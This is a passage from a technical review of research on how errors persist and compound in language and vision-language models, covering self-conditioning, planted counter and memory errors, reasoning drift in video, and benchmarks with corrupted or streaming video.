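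To find out why, Sinha and colleagues wrote the model's earlier replies themselves, varied the share that were wrong from none to all, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to the previous total, even when that total is wrong. The score therefore counts only new errors and leaves out the persistence of earlier ones.

Accuracy fell between turn 1 and turn 100 even when the history was fully correct, a drop that must come from the length of the context. It fell further as the share of wrong replies in the history rose, which is self-conditioning. Context length affected larger models less, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct. But their accuracy still fell steadily as the share of wrong replies rose. Sinha and colleagues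 suggest that the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt also leads a model to continue a pattern of mistakes, and that larger models are better at continuing patterns.

Self-conditioning disappeared when Qwen3 models ran in thinking mode, in which they write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Developers train this behaviour with reinforcement learning. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This may be because the training rewards right answers instead of likely continuations, or because the system deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh each turn. The reasoning that Sinha and colleagues inspected did not refer back to earlier answers. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step, without this training, did not remove self-conditioning.

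This result may not carry over to a stream. In the running-sum task, every word since the first turn is still in the context, so a thinking model could rebuild the total from scratch if it ignored its old answers. A VLM that has discarded its old frames can reconstruct past events only from its own notes.

Sinha and colleagues also trimmed the history of Gemma3 12B to the last few turns, and the fewer they kept, the longer it performed well. Trimming works for the running sum because the next step needs only the latest total from the past. If that total is wrong, though, trimming keeps it and removes the earlier text that could have corrected it. A kitchen robot with only ten seconds of history would soon lose the record of its sensible decisions along with its mistakes.

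When told to recheck the previous total at each turn and recalculate it if necessary, Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checks filled their context sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The thinking Qwen3 models gained almost nothing from the same instruction, and some of their checks contained new arithmetic errors.

Sinha and colleagues also looked at more realistic tasks, reading annotated records of failed runs by text-based agents. They classed a failure as resembling self-conditioning if the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake until the run failed. They estimate that this describes 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, 33% in an online shopping test, and 20% in a test of general assistants. There are no matching runs without the earlier mistake for comparison, and an agent that kept hitting the same obstacle for the same outside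 reason would produce a similar record.

### A counter ten too high

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) gives the clearest example of errors that persist without compounding. The task is again text-only. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, receives 400 records one at a time. For each record, it must write how many it has seen so far, copy a code and a short token, add two numbers, and flag the code if it has appeared before. Serval scores each part separately and keeps the model's replies in its history.

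Without intervention, the model made no counter errors in 20 runs of 400 steps, and none when Serval repeated them on a second machine. In a further test, Serval changed the count in the model's latest reply at about step 100 to ten more than the true number. Sixteen to twenty steps later, the count was still exactly ten too high in all 20 runs. In a parallel set of runs, Serval gave the true count before every later record, and the model returned to it within two steps in all 20.

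After the change, the model kept correctly adding one to a wrong number. The model was instructed to carry the count forward, and nothing in a new record shows that the count is wrong. The experiment therefore shows how long an error can last when new input doesn't contradict it, but not how the model would respond to a frame that clearly contradicted the count.

A further experiment tested whether one correction is enough. This time Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record, which broke the counter in 15 of 20 runs within 200 steps. In another 20 runs with the same irrelevant text, Serval gave the true count once, just after the first counter error. Fifteen of these runs had an error to correct:

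| After a single reminder | Runs |
|---|---|
| Count never right again | 5 |
| Right at the next step, wrong again within five steps | 1 |
| Right for at least five steps, wrong later | 4 |
| Right until the end of the run | 4 |
| Too few steps left to tell | 1 |

A test covering only the next five steps would have counted 8 of the 15 runs as recovered, but half of those later relapsed. With a reminder before every record, none of the 20 runs had a counter error, while 19 had errors with neutral filler of the same length. Serval supplied the true count from outside, so a deployed system would need its own reliable source.

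The irrelevant text had no clear effect on how well the model added the two numbers in the current record, so a score based on the current input alone would not have shown the error in the counter. Similarly, a VLM on a stream could have normal frame-by-frame accuracy while its count or list of finished steps is wrong. The result also makes the control for length more important, because irrelevant text lowered LLaVA's score on questions about a photograph by only 6 points, but here it was enough to corrupt a value that the model had to carry from step to step.

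Serval's task also produced late errors that propagation does not explain. The model became worse at flagging repeated codes after step 200, even in runs that had been free of errors until then. Counting only steps with no earlier error in the run, it made 3 mistakes in 2,682 steps before step 200 and 5 in 385 after it. These numbers are small, and the later repeats were harder because the original codes lay further back in the history. But the error rate can evidently climb during a run without any earlier error to cause it.

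### False statements in a stored memory

An error in a stored memory can outlast the conversation that produced it. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in text conversations with two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo3-7B. They built 144 conversations of 15 turns each, planted an error in the model's reply at turn 3 and traced it over the next 12 turns.

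Xiao and colleagues prepared two versions of the reply at turn 3, one right and one wrong but otherwise as similar as possible. A reply can affect later turns because the system may write it into memory and because the user may base the next question on it. Another language model played the user, so they could choose separately which version went into memory and which the user saw. This gave four versions of each conversation.

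A user can carry a model's error back into the conversation. For example, if a kitchen assistant wrongly says that a pot is full, the user may then ask how long it will take to boil. Deleting the assistant's memory would not remove the error, because the user still believes the pot is full. When an error propagates through the world, the physical scene preserves it in the same way.

Xiao and colleagues looked for the error in four places: the stored memory, the model's ordinary replies, its reply to a direct question about the false fact, and the probabilities it gave to the false and true answers. They subtracted the clean conversation's result from each measurement. On the first turn after it was planted, the error raised the share of ordinary replies containing the false claim by 58 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 64 for OLMo3-7B. By the twelfth turn, these effects had shrunk to 4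 and 7 points.

The planted error stayed in the memory after it had disappeared from ordinary replies, and a direct question could still bring it out. Some replies that appeared to correct the error had therefore only omitted it. At the first turn, a direct question produced the false claim more often than in the clean conversation, by 94 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 77 points for OLMo3-7B. For Qwen2.5-7B, the planted error also made the false answer about 6.6 times as likely, per token, relative to the true one.

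The error had a stronger and longer effect through memory than through the user's questions, which mattered mainly when they brought the subject up again. To confirm this, Xiao and colleagues restored parts of the Qwen2.5-7B conversations to their clean versions three turns after the error, then asked direct questions for the rest of the conversation.

| What they restored | Remaining effect on direct questions | Reduction |
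|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.8 points | – |
| The dialogue | 12.9 points | 27.5% |
| The memory | 5.3 points | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.3 points | 98.3% |

A real system could not use these repairs, because they relied on clean copies that only the experimenters had. The repairs show where the error was, and they suggest that clearing the chat but keeping the notes would remove only a small part of the problem.

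How long the error lasted also depended on the memory's design. In the main experiment, the system rewrote a single running summary after each turn, and the error gradually dropped out. Each rewrite can drop a true fact as well as an error. In an alternative design, the system stored each exchange as a separate entry and fetched the three most relevant ones for each new question. The false entry stayed in the store, and the effect on memory remained high throughout.

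Xiao and colleagues kept only conversations in which the wrong reply had put the error into memory and the right reply had not, which left 125 for one model and 120 for the other. They therefore measured what happens to an error once it is stored, but not how often a wrong reply ends up in memory. They used another model to judge whether each text contained the false claim. Rates were lower overall with a second judge, but the pattern over time and the difference between the routes were the same.

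Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MEMGUARD*, traced unplanted errors in text conversations back to their source. When a system answered a question that the conversation gave no basis for answering, they traced 97.7% of the errors to the writing of the memory, where unsupported or overgeneralised claims got in. When the conversation contained the right answer but the system still got it wrong, they traced 63.8% of the errors to retrieval, where the system failed to fetch the right entry or ranked it too low. Experiments that plant a false note therefore skip the writing stage, and even an accurate memory can lead to a wrong answer if retrieval fails.

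### One update, two outcomes

Choi and colleagues recorded errors that nobody had planted. Their text-only agent in a simulated house had a note that placed it in the bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The next observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The updated note corrected the room but repeated the error about the pot.

This is a harder case for the model than Serval's counter, where no new record contradicted the wrong number. Here the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty the whole time. A single observation contradicted both false claims, but the update corrected only the location. Over the following updates, the false claim about the pot remained despite repeated reports that the pot was empty, then became vague, and finally disappeared without a correction. The location also became wrong again.

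A recovery rate for whole notes is hard to apply to this update, which corrects some of the error and keeps the rest. The rate needs to be calculated over individual claims. Choi and colleagues picked this run after seeing the results, so it is evidence that mixed updates happen, but not of how common they are.

Choi and colleagues also trained the model with altered memories. They changed the incoming note, measured how much the model's internal representation of the next note changed in response, and penalised the model whenever the second change was larger than the first. As with the growth factors in the imitation-learning puzzle, a disturbance that shrinks at every update eventually dies out. With this penalty, the agent completed 127 of 134 unfamiliar household tasks, compared with 124 without it. Training the model to predict progress towards a reward did slightly better, with 128.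 Differences of three or four tasks are too small to support firm conclusions, and Choi and colleagues warn that a higher task score isn't evidence that false claims disappeared any sooner.

### When written reasoning overrides the video

A model can also introduce an error into its own context within a single answer. If it writes out its reasoning first, each sentence becomes part of the input for the next. In *When Thinking Drifts*, Luo, Xue and colleagues (2025) gave three open VLMs (Video-R1 and two versions of Qwen2.5-VL) the same questions about recorded video and asked either for a direct answer or for reasoning followed by an answer. Across ten benchmarks, reasoning first often lowered accuracy.

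In one example from Luo and colleagues, a person in a video picks up a red hairdryer and puts it on the floor, and nothing indicates that it was ever plugged in. The model has to say whether, assuming the hairdryer doesn't work, it was already unplugged at the start or the person unplugged it during the video. The model writes that the person plugged it in, then reasons that the person might have unplugged it later. The logic is fairly sensible, but it starts from an event that the video does not show. Luo and colleagues call this visual thinking drift.

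They attribute this to the growing text, which gradually outweighs the video. Early in the answer, the video still affects the next word. As the text gets longer, the model's attention shifts towards what it has already written, and nothing in the process makes it recheck the frames. They add that the chance of an error-free chain falls with its length, as in the earlier $p^t$ formula.

Comparing the two kinds of prompt cannot establish this explanation by itself, because the prompts produce entirely different texts, not texts that differ by one false sentence. Some results do fit it. Reasoning hurt most on quick perceptual judgements, such as whether the scene changes, and helped on tasks that need several steps, such as counting how often objects move. A majority vote over 20 reasoned answers improved accuracy considerably. Voting would not correct a misreading of the video that recurred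 in every answer, so many of the errors must vary from one attempt to the next.

This only appears to contradict Sinha and colleagues, who found that thinking protects a model from its past errors. Their models received the dictionary and all the words as text. In the video questions, the model has to put what it sees into words before it can reason about it, and a mistake at that point becomes a premise for everything that follows. Reinforcement learning alone doesn't seem to fix this, since Video-R1 was trained with it and still lost accuracy when it reasoned. Thinking may therefore protect a VLM from the wrong answers in its history while exposing it to new errors in the reasoning itself.

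Luo and colleagues addressed the drift more directly through the training reward. Another language model judges whether the reasoning refers to relevant details that are really in the video, and the model being trained gets extra reward only if the reasoning passes and the answer is correct. Accuracy on the ten benchmarks rose by an average of 4 percentage points over the starting model, and by at most 9.

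### Planted errors and a model's own

A planted error may be easier to spot than one the model would make itself. For MMHalSnowball, ChatGPT was told to write a wrong answer that was visually very different from the right one. Serval's planted count was off by ten, whereas the counter's natural failures under one kind of inserted text usually began with a single missed record. If models accept such obvious errors, they might well accept subtler ones.

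Planted errors can also be more persuasive than natural ones. Zhong and colleagues changed the other details of each description to agree with the wrong answer, so the model received a consistent false account. A model's own error may be one wrong detail in an otherwise accurate description, and the accurate details could help expose it.

Zhong and colleagues ran a small pilot using the models' own mistakes. They asked GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 to describe pictures, waited for a hallucination and then asked about it. For questions that the models answered correctly when asked separately, more than 59% of the answers given after the hallucination repeated it, so natural errors can snowball too. The figure excludes every case in which the model also got the separate question wrong, so it is not the share of all natural errors that persist. The excluded cases may be common, since a picture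 that confuses a model once is likely to confuse it again. Excluding them is right for measuring propagation, because the picture may have caused both mistakes, but it would make a forecast of total mistakes too low.

A larger limitation is that none of these tests uses a continuous stream. The experiments that follow a planted error over many steps use text, while MMHalSnowball tests one question about a single photograph. Luo and colleagues use video, but the drift happens within one answer about a finished clip. In a real stream, new frames keep arriving and could correct the error, while the frames that show what happened earlier drop out of the context. The scene also changes, so the note "the pot is empty" may be accurate at second 3 and wrong at second 20. A model therefore has to distinguish a note that was wrong when it was written from one that is out of date.

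A flip rate may be a poor estimate of the recovery rate $r$ of the two-state chain. Given a false description, LLaVA 7B still correctly answered about 19% of the questions it could otherwise answer. If it had a 19% chance of correcting the error on every new frame, an error would last about five frames on average. But the next frame usually looks almost the same and the false sentence is still in the history, so a model that has just failed will probably fail again. Each new wrong answer also adds another false sentence. Five frames could therefore be a serious underestimate, and only a test that continues after the first wrong answer can measure how long the error lasts.

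## Frames corrupted for a while and then restored

Corrupting the video lets the model make its own mistakes, whereas a planted error might be one it would never have made unprompted. The experimenter blurs or darkens some frames, then restores clean ones and checks whether the model's answers are still wrong. In the kitchen example, grease would cover the lens until second 10 and then be wiped off. If the model still reports a full pot at second 15, with a clear view of bare metal, the current picture can't explain the mistake.

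Lin, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *DIQ-H*, express the design with an original frame $I_t^*$ and a corruption $\mathcal{D}$ that stops after step $k$:

$$I_t = \begin{cases} \mathcal{D}(I_t^*) & \text{if } t \le k \\ I_t^* & \text{if } t > k \end{cases}$$

The experimenter measures the error rate on the answers after step $k$, when the corruption has ended. Some of these answers would be wrong anyway, so the experimenter also needs an uncorrupted run on the same video. The new frames are identical in both runs from step $k+1$ onwards, so any difference in the error rate is an effect of the corrupted stretch.

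That effect may come from the greasy frames rather than from the model's wrong answers, because the frames are still in its context and can mislead it at second 15 just as they did at second 5. To separate the two causes, the experimenter can keep the greasy frames but replace the wrong answers with right ones. If the errors continue, the stored frames are enough to cause them.

The choice of question matters too. A clean frame at second 15 shows whether there is water in the pot at that point, but not whether there was any at second 5. If the frames around second 5 were corrupted, a wrong answer about second 5 may only mean that the model never had the evidence.

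Video compression can also spoil the test. Codecs store many frames as changes relative to other frames, so damage to one frame can spread to the frames that depend on it, as *Blind Bitstream-corrupted Video Recovery via Metadata-guided Diffusion Model* (2026) explains. If the experimenter damages the video file up to second 10, the frame at second 11 may be damaged too. The experimenter can avoid this by restoring the original frames after decoding. With a simulated robot, the experimenter can remove a misleading patch partway through a run, but the arm will have moved by then.

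### Corruption of the whole clip

Most tests of bad video never restore the picture. Yang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *INFACT*, apply noise or motion blur to every frame of a clip, or compress the whole clip heavily. The model receives 16 evenly spaced frames and answers one question. Their measure, the Resist Rate, is the share of questions answered correctly on the clean clip that the model still answers correctly on the degraded one:

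$$\text{Resist Rate} = \frac{\text{questions right on both the clean and the degraded clip}}{\text{questions right on the clean clip}}$$

On questions about what the video shows, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 89.8% across the three kinds of degradation, GPT-5.1 averaged 86.5%, and twelve open models averaged between 72.4% and 83.1%. In samples of 200 degraded clips per method, people judged at least 98.5% of the questions still answerable, and their majority answer almost always matched the original one.

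These figures measure robustness but not persistence, because the model never gets a clean frame after the corrupted ones and answers only once. Two models could have the same Resist Rate even if only one of them would recover when clean frames returned.

Another test in *INFACT* affects only part of the video. It overlays subtitles on randomly chosen segments, some irrelevant and some written to suggest a wrong answer. For all twelve open models, these subtitles did more damage on average than degrading every frame. VideoLLaMA2-7B kept 76.4% of its right answers when every frame was degraded, but only 56.4% when some segments carried the subtitles. This fits Zhong and colleagues' finding that a false description can override a photograph. But the model answers only once, with all the sampled frames in context, so the test doesn't show whether a false subtitle keeps causing errors after it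 disappears.

In *GRAPE-Bench*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pair each clean video with an artificially corrupted version and ask the same questions about both. Corruption lowered the accuracy of the 23 open models tested by 7.8 to 11.4 percentage points. The model answers each question independently, so this again tests robustness. They also collected driving videos filmed in real rain, snow, fog and darkness. MiniCPM-V 4.5 beat Cosmos-Reason2-8B under all four artificial versions of these conditions but lost to it under all four real ones. A ranking of models on simulated blur or noise may therefore not hold for a real dirty lens.

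### The DIQ-H benchmark

Lin and colleagues built DIQ-H to test whether a model's errors continue after the corruption ends. It has more than 500 image sequences and 12 kinds of degradation in three groups: optical faults such as motion blur and glare, sensor faults such as low-light noise and dead pixels, and compression artefacts. The blur simulates a shaking camera, and the compression reduces the video to 1–5 megabits per second. The model answers questions in one continuing dialogue as the frames arrive.

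The sequences follow three schedules. In early corruption, the first frames are bad and the later ones are clean. Late corruption reverses that order, and in intermittent corruption the bad frames come and go. Early corruption most closely matches the design above. Late corruption cannot test recovery because no clean frames follow the bad ones.

DIQ-H has three measures. The hallucination rate $\mathcal{H}$ is the share of all $N_{\text{total}}$ responses that are not factually grounded:

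$$\mathcal{H} = \left(1 - \frac{N_{\text{valid}}}{N_{\text{total}}}\right) \times 100\%$$

The recovery rate $\mathcal{R}$ is the share of $E$ observed mistakes for which the final output matches the reference answer:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E} \mathbb{1}\!\left(y_i^{\text{final}} = y_i^{\text{gt}}\right) \times 100\%$$

Temporal consistency $\mathcal{T}$ is the share of $T$ questions about the order of events for which the output $o_j$ satisfies a logical condition $\phi_j$, such as one event coming before another:

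$$\mathcal{T} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\!\left(o_j \models \phi_j\right) \times 100\%$$

The 16 models in the main results date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are now of historical interest. These are seven of them:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Recovery rate | Temporal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.7% | 78.5% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.2% | 75.3% | 70.6% |
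| Llama 3 90B | 19.8% | 63.7% | 59.4% |
| NVLM-D 72B | 22.4% | 60.5% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.3% | 52.4% | 46.9% |
| LLaVA 7B | 27.5% | 41.2% | 32.5% |
| Phi-3 Vision | 31.4% | 38.9% | 29.8% |

Models that made fewer errors generally recovered from a larger share of them, although the recovery rates of NVLM-D and GPT-4o mini differed by 8 points while their hallucination rates were almost the same. Lin and colleagues say their experiments confirm that hallucinations persist after the picture clears. In their example, a model mistakes a red car for a blue truck in one bad frame and keeps calling it a blue truck in the clean frames that follow. But they give no error rate for the clean frames alone and don't break the results down by schedule.

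### Why the recovery rates are hard to interpret

The formula's main weakness is its denominator. It counts mistakes, but the definition doesn't specify how to match each mistake to a "final" output. Suppose a model gets the first five questions of a ten-question sequence wrong and the last five right, then gets only the last question wrong in a second sequence. The result is 83% if we count mistakes, since five of the six end in a right answer, but 50% if we count sequences. The mistake in the second sequence also could not have been corrected, because nothing came after it.

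The questions also change during a sequence. In one example from Lin and colleagues, the question is which object was there two frames ago but has since disappeared. If the last question is about a different object from the one the model got wrong, a right answer doesn't show that the model corrected its earlier error.

A recovery rate also needs a baseline, because a model with no memory would appear to recover whenever it could read the last frame. If GPT-4o's errors were independent, its final answer after a mistake would be wrong about 16.7% of the time, like any other answer, but the actual figure is 21.5%. For Phi-3 Vision, the corresponding figures are 31.4% and 61.1%. Errors therefore seem to cluster, slightly in GPT-4o and heavily in Phi-3 Vision. Errors that carry over from one answer to the next would produce this pattern, but so would a few sequences that are difficult from start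 to finish. Heckman draws the same distinction in his account of unemployment.

Runs on clean video could help distinguish these explanations, but the main results don't include any. The text gives a comparison for only one model, LLaVA 7B, whose hallucination rate rose from 16.9% on clean sequences to 27.5% on degraded ones. That 10.6-point increase combines answers on bad frames with answers on any restored ones. If half the answers came on bad frames, a 21.2-point increase on those and no increase on the rest would produce the same average.

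The benchmark also adjusts the corruption to the model. Its severity at step $t$ is

$$\lambda_t = \alpha\,\text{EPI}_{t-1} + \beta\,\text{HR}_{t-1}$$

where $\text{EPI}$ is the model's accuracy on the previous frame, $\text{HR}$ is the share of that answer that was hallucinated, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. Two models can therefore get different pictures of the same scene, which makes their scores hard to compare. There is a worse problem if $\beta$ is large compared with $\alpha$. A hallucination at one frame then makes the next picture worse, and the worse picture makes another hallucination more likely. The benchmark itself would be spreading the error, even for a model that kept no history.

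The reference answers may also be wrong, because they come from a small VLM, Qwen-VL-7B. Lin and colleagues run it several times on slightly altered versions of each image and accept an answer if the outputs agree closely enough. This removes unstable answers but would keep a misreading that is the same every time. They report that the filtering improves the annotations by 15.3%, which they describe in one place as an average gain in accuracy and in another as the largest reduction in hallucination error. Neither measure shows how many of the final reference answers are wrong. If GPT-4o gives the right answer where the reference is wrong, the benchmark counts a mistake, and it counts GPT-4o as recovered only if GPT-4o switches to the wrong answer.

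### Corrupting one tenth of a video

In *Mitigating Behavioral Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models for Sequential Images*, You, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested how the timing of corruption affects behavioural hallucinations, in which a model describes an action that the images don't show, such as a child washing a bowl that is sitting on a table. They divided each video into ten equal segments, corrupted one segment at a time with Gaussian blur or by covering a random 20% of the picture, and measured the change in hallucinations. Corrupting the first tenth had the largest effect, and corrupting the last frames had almost none. They conclude that early errors spread and grow through the sequence.

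The numbers behind this conclusion are unclear. According to the text, noise in the first tenth of the frames accounts for 76.7% of behavioural hallucinations, and noise in the middle frames accounts for 42%. These can't be shares of one total, because they add up to 118.7%. According to the chart's caption, it shows hallucination rates after corruption at different stages, so the figures probably mean that 76.7% of responses contained a behavioural hallucination when the first tenth of the frames was corrupted, and 42% did when the middle frames were. If so, the effect of the corruption is the increase over the rate for the clean video, which the text doesn't give.

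It is also unclear what the model had seen before it started writing. You and colleagues say that the model processes the frames in sequence, so that an early mistake leads to later ones. Their appendix says that the model captions each image individually, but that passage describes how they generated captions and may not apply to this experiment. The result means something different in each case:

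| What the model has when it writes | What a large effect of early corruption would mean |
|---|---|
| One image and no history | Early frames can't affect later captions, so the opening images matter more for another reason |
| The whole video, before a single description | The model is sensitive to where the bad frames are |
| Each frame in turn, with its earlier captions | Early errors may be propagating through time |

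In the second case, early frames would have a strong effect even if the model never made an early mistake. The language part of most VLMs processes tokens in order, and the encoding of each token depends on the tokens before it. Blur in the first segment can therefore change how the model encodes all ten segments, while blur in the last changes only that one. The model may also describe events in order, so that a false first sentence affects later ones. That would be propagation within one answer, like the drift that Luo and colleagues found in written reasoning. A model on a stream, by contrast, has to answer before the clean frames arrive.

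You et al. also found more hallucinations in longer videos and at higher frame rates, which they take as further evidence of a snowball effect. But they label each response as a whole as either hallucinated or not. If longer videos lead to longer descriptions, the hallucination rate would rise even if errors were independent, as in the $p^t$ formula.

Their remedy, SHE, does not depend on this explanation. It compares the model's internal representation of each action it describes with the representations of the image patches, and treats an action that matches no patch well as a hallucination. It then adjusts the image features $E$ using the text representation $e$ of the false action:

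$$E' = E - \alpha\,\frac{E \cdot e}{\lVert e \rVert^2}\,e$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the part of the image features that points in the direction of the false action. The method uses a larger $\alpha$ when the match is poor. With its base value of 4 to 5, $\alpha$ is above 1 for any match score below about 0.75, so for those actions the method reverses this part of the features instead of just removing it.

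On Mementos, a benchmark of image sequences, SHE reduced one measure of behavioural hallucination in Qwen2.5-VL to 35.9, compared with 38.9 for the best of three rival methods. You et al. did not repeat the ten-segment experiment with SHE, so there is no evidence that it makes early corruption less harmful. SHE also uses frames from both before and after the one it corrects, so on a stream it would have to wait for the later ones.

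### Bad frames among good ones

Newer work comes closer to real footage, in which only some frames are bad. *Confidence-Aware Tool Orchestration for Robust Video Understanding* (He, Choi and Yoon, 2026) describes a "Blind Trust Problem", in which video models treat every frame as equally reliable. In one example, a 24-frame dashcam clip shows a junction on a rainy evening. Some frames have glare from headlights, some are blurred by the wiper, and in four a truck blocks the view. A standard model identifies the white sedan that ran the red light but misreads its number plate, even though other frames show the plate clearly.

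Their system, Robust-TO, first scores each frame for blur, brightness and occlusion. It then selects frames that are both reliable and relevant to the question and passes them to specialised tools that, for example, read text or detect objects. Each tool returns its result with a confidence score, which is lower if the frames were poor. In the dashcam example, the system leaves out the frames with the truck and reads the plate correctly.

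The abstract says that such corruption can cost leading models 15 to 30 percentage points. The losses in the paper's own results, on questions about city videos, are smaller:

| System | Clean video | Average over five corruptions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 32.2% | 5.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.3% | 38.1% | 6.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 26.9% | 17.5% | 9.4 points |
| Video-R1 (Qwen3-VL 7B) | 52.0% | 48.5% | 3.5 points |
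| Robust-TO (Qwen3-VL 7B) | 57.3% | 54.3% | 3.0 points |

Robust-TO was the most accurate, but its accuracy fell only half a point less than that of Video-R1 with the same underlying model. It already had most of its lead on clean video.

The model gives one answer per clip, after all the frames are available, so these results can't show whether errors persist either. They do show how a persistent error might start. If a system writes the misread plate into its memory without recording that the frame was blurred, the model can't tell from the note that it should prefer a clearer view later. Robust-TO keeps the source frames and their quality scores with each result, and a streaming memory could do the same. The scoring would have to change, though, because Robust-TO scales each kind of degradation between the best and worst frames of the whole clip, and on a stream the later frames don't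 exist yet. The scores are also relative, so the sharpest frame of a uniformly blurred clip still gets a perfect score for sharpness.

Few tests in this field follow a model from one moment to the next. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 19 benchmarks for hallucination in video models, only one of which uses streaming video. Another, NOAH, inserts a contradictory clip into a video and checks whether the model ignores it and instead describes events that fit the surrounding scenes. A model that fails this test disregards accurate evidence because of the surrounding context. A model could disregard a clean frame in the same way after a run of bad ones.

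*Cog-VADU* (2026) measures recovery over time for a system that looks for unusual events in video one segment at a time. The experimenters inserted a false explanation into the system's context instead of corrupting the frames, using three kinds of false text on each of 20 videos. The system recovered in all 60 cases, with a median recovery time of one segment. This is far better than the results for false descriptions of photographs, and the paper attributes it to the fresh visual evidence the model processes in every segment.

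Some recoveries were slow. When the false text described a masked person with a weapon, the median recovery still took one segment, but the mean was 5.4, so the slower half of the 20 videos must have averaged about 10 segments or more. The slow cases were videos in which the picture didn't clearly contradict the text, such as dim surveillance footage with partly hidden figures. A camera that is still dark or dirty when the model makes a mistake would create the same conditions, so recovery may be slowest in the situations that cause the most errors.

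## Benchmarks on recorded video streams

A benchmark built on recorded video is an open-loop test, meaning the model's outputs don't affect what it sees next, so it can only reveal errors that spread through information the model carries forward. To reveal these errors, the model must still have its earlier answers or notes when it answers again. The right answer should also change during the video, because otherwise the benchmark can't distinguish a model that never updates its answer from one that keeps checking. Finally, the results have to record where in the sequence each error occurred, since the average score is the same whether ten errors are scattered across a video or clustered after the first one.

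Many "streaming" tests lack the first property. *Don't Pause! Every prediction matters in a streaming video* (Chatterjee, Pang and colleagues, 2026) calls the usual procedure "pause-ask-play". The tester stops the video at a fixed time, asks about a current or past event, takes one answer and moves on. In practice, testers cut long videos into short clips. If the model starts afresh on each clip, a mistake in one clip cannot cause a mistake in the next.

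Questions in these tests often require little information from earlier in the video, so a model with a badly corrupted memory could still do well on them. Chatterjee and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL only the four latest frames, and it scored 82.3% on the real-time questions of OVO-Bench, one of the two most widely used streaming benchmarks. The best of four open streaming models scored 71.3%. In *TwinPast*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked 400 questions that OVO-Bench and the other popular benchmark, StreamingBench, class as being about past events. Three or four recent frames were enough to answer 32% of them. Given only the text of the questions and options, DeepSeek-Flash correctly answered 49.6% of 4,276 questions from the two benchmarks. In one set of 186 questions, the right answer was always "Unable to answer".

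### One question, several right answers

*RTV-Bench* (Xun, Tao and colleagues, 2025) is built around questions whose answers depend on when they are asked, such as "What is person A holding?" Its 552 videos cover driving, sport and first-person activity, and average 18 minutes. Each group of questions has two basic ones with fixed answers and a harder one whose right answer changes as the scene unfolds. If person A swaps a cup for a phone, a model that keeps answering "a cup" loses marks from then on.

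The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are now mainly of historical interest:

| Model | Accuracy, fixed answers | Accuracy, changing answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.5% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.5% | 38.6% |
| InternLM-XComposer2.5-OmniLive | 59.1% | 38.2% |
| VITA-1.5 | 55.1% | 36.3% |
| VideoLLaMA2 7B | 45.8% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 31.4% | 34.4% |

Outdated answers may explain only part of the gap between the columns, because the questions with changing answers are also harder by design, and a wrong answer is not necessarily an outdated one. A more useful figure would be the share of wrong answers that were correct the last time the question was asked.

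A stale answer would not show that a model had copied its earlier answer. Xun and colleagues gave the ordinary video models only the segment relevant to each question, so these models had no earlier answer to copy. The models built for live video, InternLM-XComposer2.5-OmniLive and VITA-1.5, answered from a running state that summarises the video so far. If one of them still reports the cup, old frames may be dominating that state. Testing whether the earlier answer had any influence would require a run with a different earlier answer.

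RTV-Bench also has a stricter score, which credits a right answer to a harder question only if the model also got the basic questions in the same group right. GPT-4o scored 22.1. If its answers to two basic questions and a harder one were independent, its accuracies would give a score of about 14 ($0.565^2 \times 0.447$). So right answers tend to occur together, as do wrong ones. A clear video makes all three questions easier, so, as with Heckman's urns, this pattern needn't mean that one answer affected another.

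### Two pasts, one present

TwinPast tests whether a model uses the past at all. It consists of 350 pairs of videos, A and B, joined from up to three parts:

$$V^A = P \oplus H^A \oplus R, \qquad V^B = P \oplus H^B \oplus R$$

The two videos have the same ending, $R$, and the same optional opening, $P$, and differ only in the middle part, $H$. For example, someone might put scissors into a box before a wallet in one video and after it in the other. The question and options are the same for both videos, but the correct answers differ. The shared ending has a median length of 30 seconds, so a model can't determine the correct answer from the last few frames alone.

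The main score, PairAcc, is the share of pairs on which the model gets both videos right. Yang and colleagues split it into two factors:

$$\text{PairAcc} = D \times C, \qquad D = \frac{n_{\text{diff}}}{N}, \qquad C = \frac{n_{\text{both}}}{n_{\text{diff}}}$$

$N$ is the number of pairs, $n_{\text{diff}}$ is the number on which the model gives two different valid answers, and $n_{\text{both}}$ is the number on which both answers are right. $D$ measures how often the answer changes when the past changes, and $C$ measures how often those changes are correct. Neither is very informative alone. Uniform guessing would give different answers on 60% of pairs, and both answers would be right on 30% of those, so PairAcc would be 18%.

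| Who answered | $D$ | $C$ | PairAcc |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Watched once, question at the end** | | | |
| People | 70.9% | 92.3% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash-Realtime | 57.1% | 86.0% | 49.1% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 56.0% | 82.7% | 46.3% |
| OneStreamer | 38.0% | 69.2% | 26.3% |
| **Had the whole video and the question together** | | | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 93.7% | 97.6% | 91.4% |
| People, with replay | 91.1% | 96.9% | 88.3% |
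| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 89.1% | 93.0% | 82.9% |

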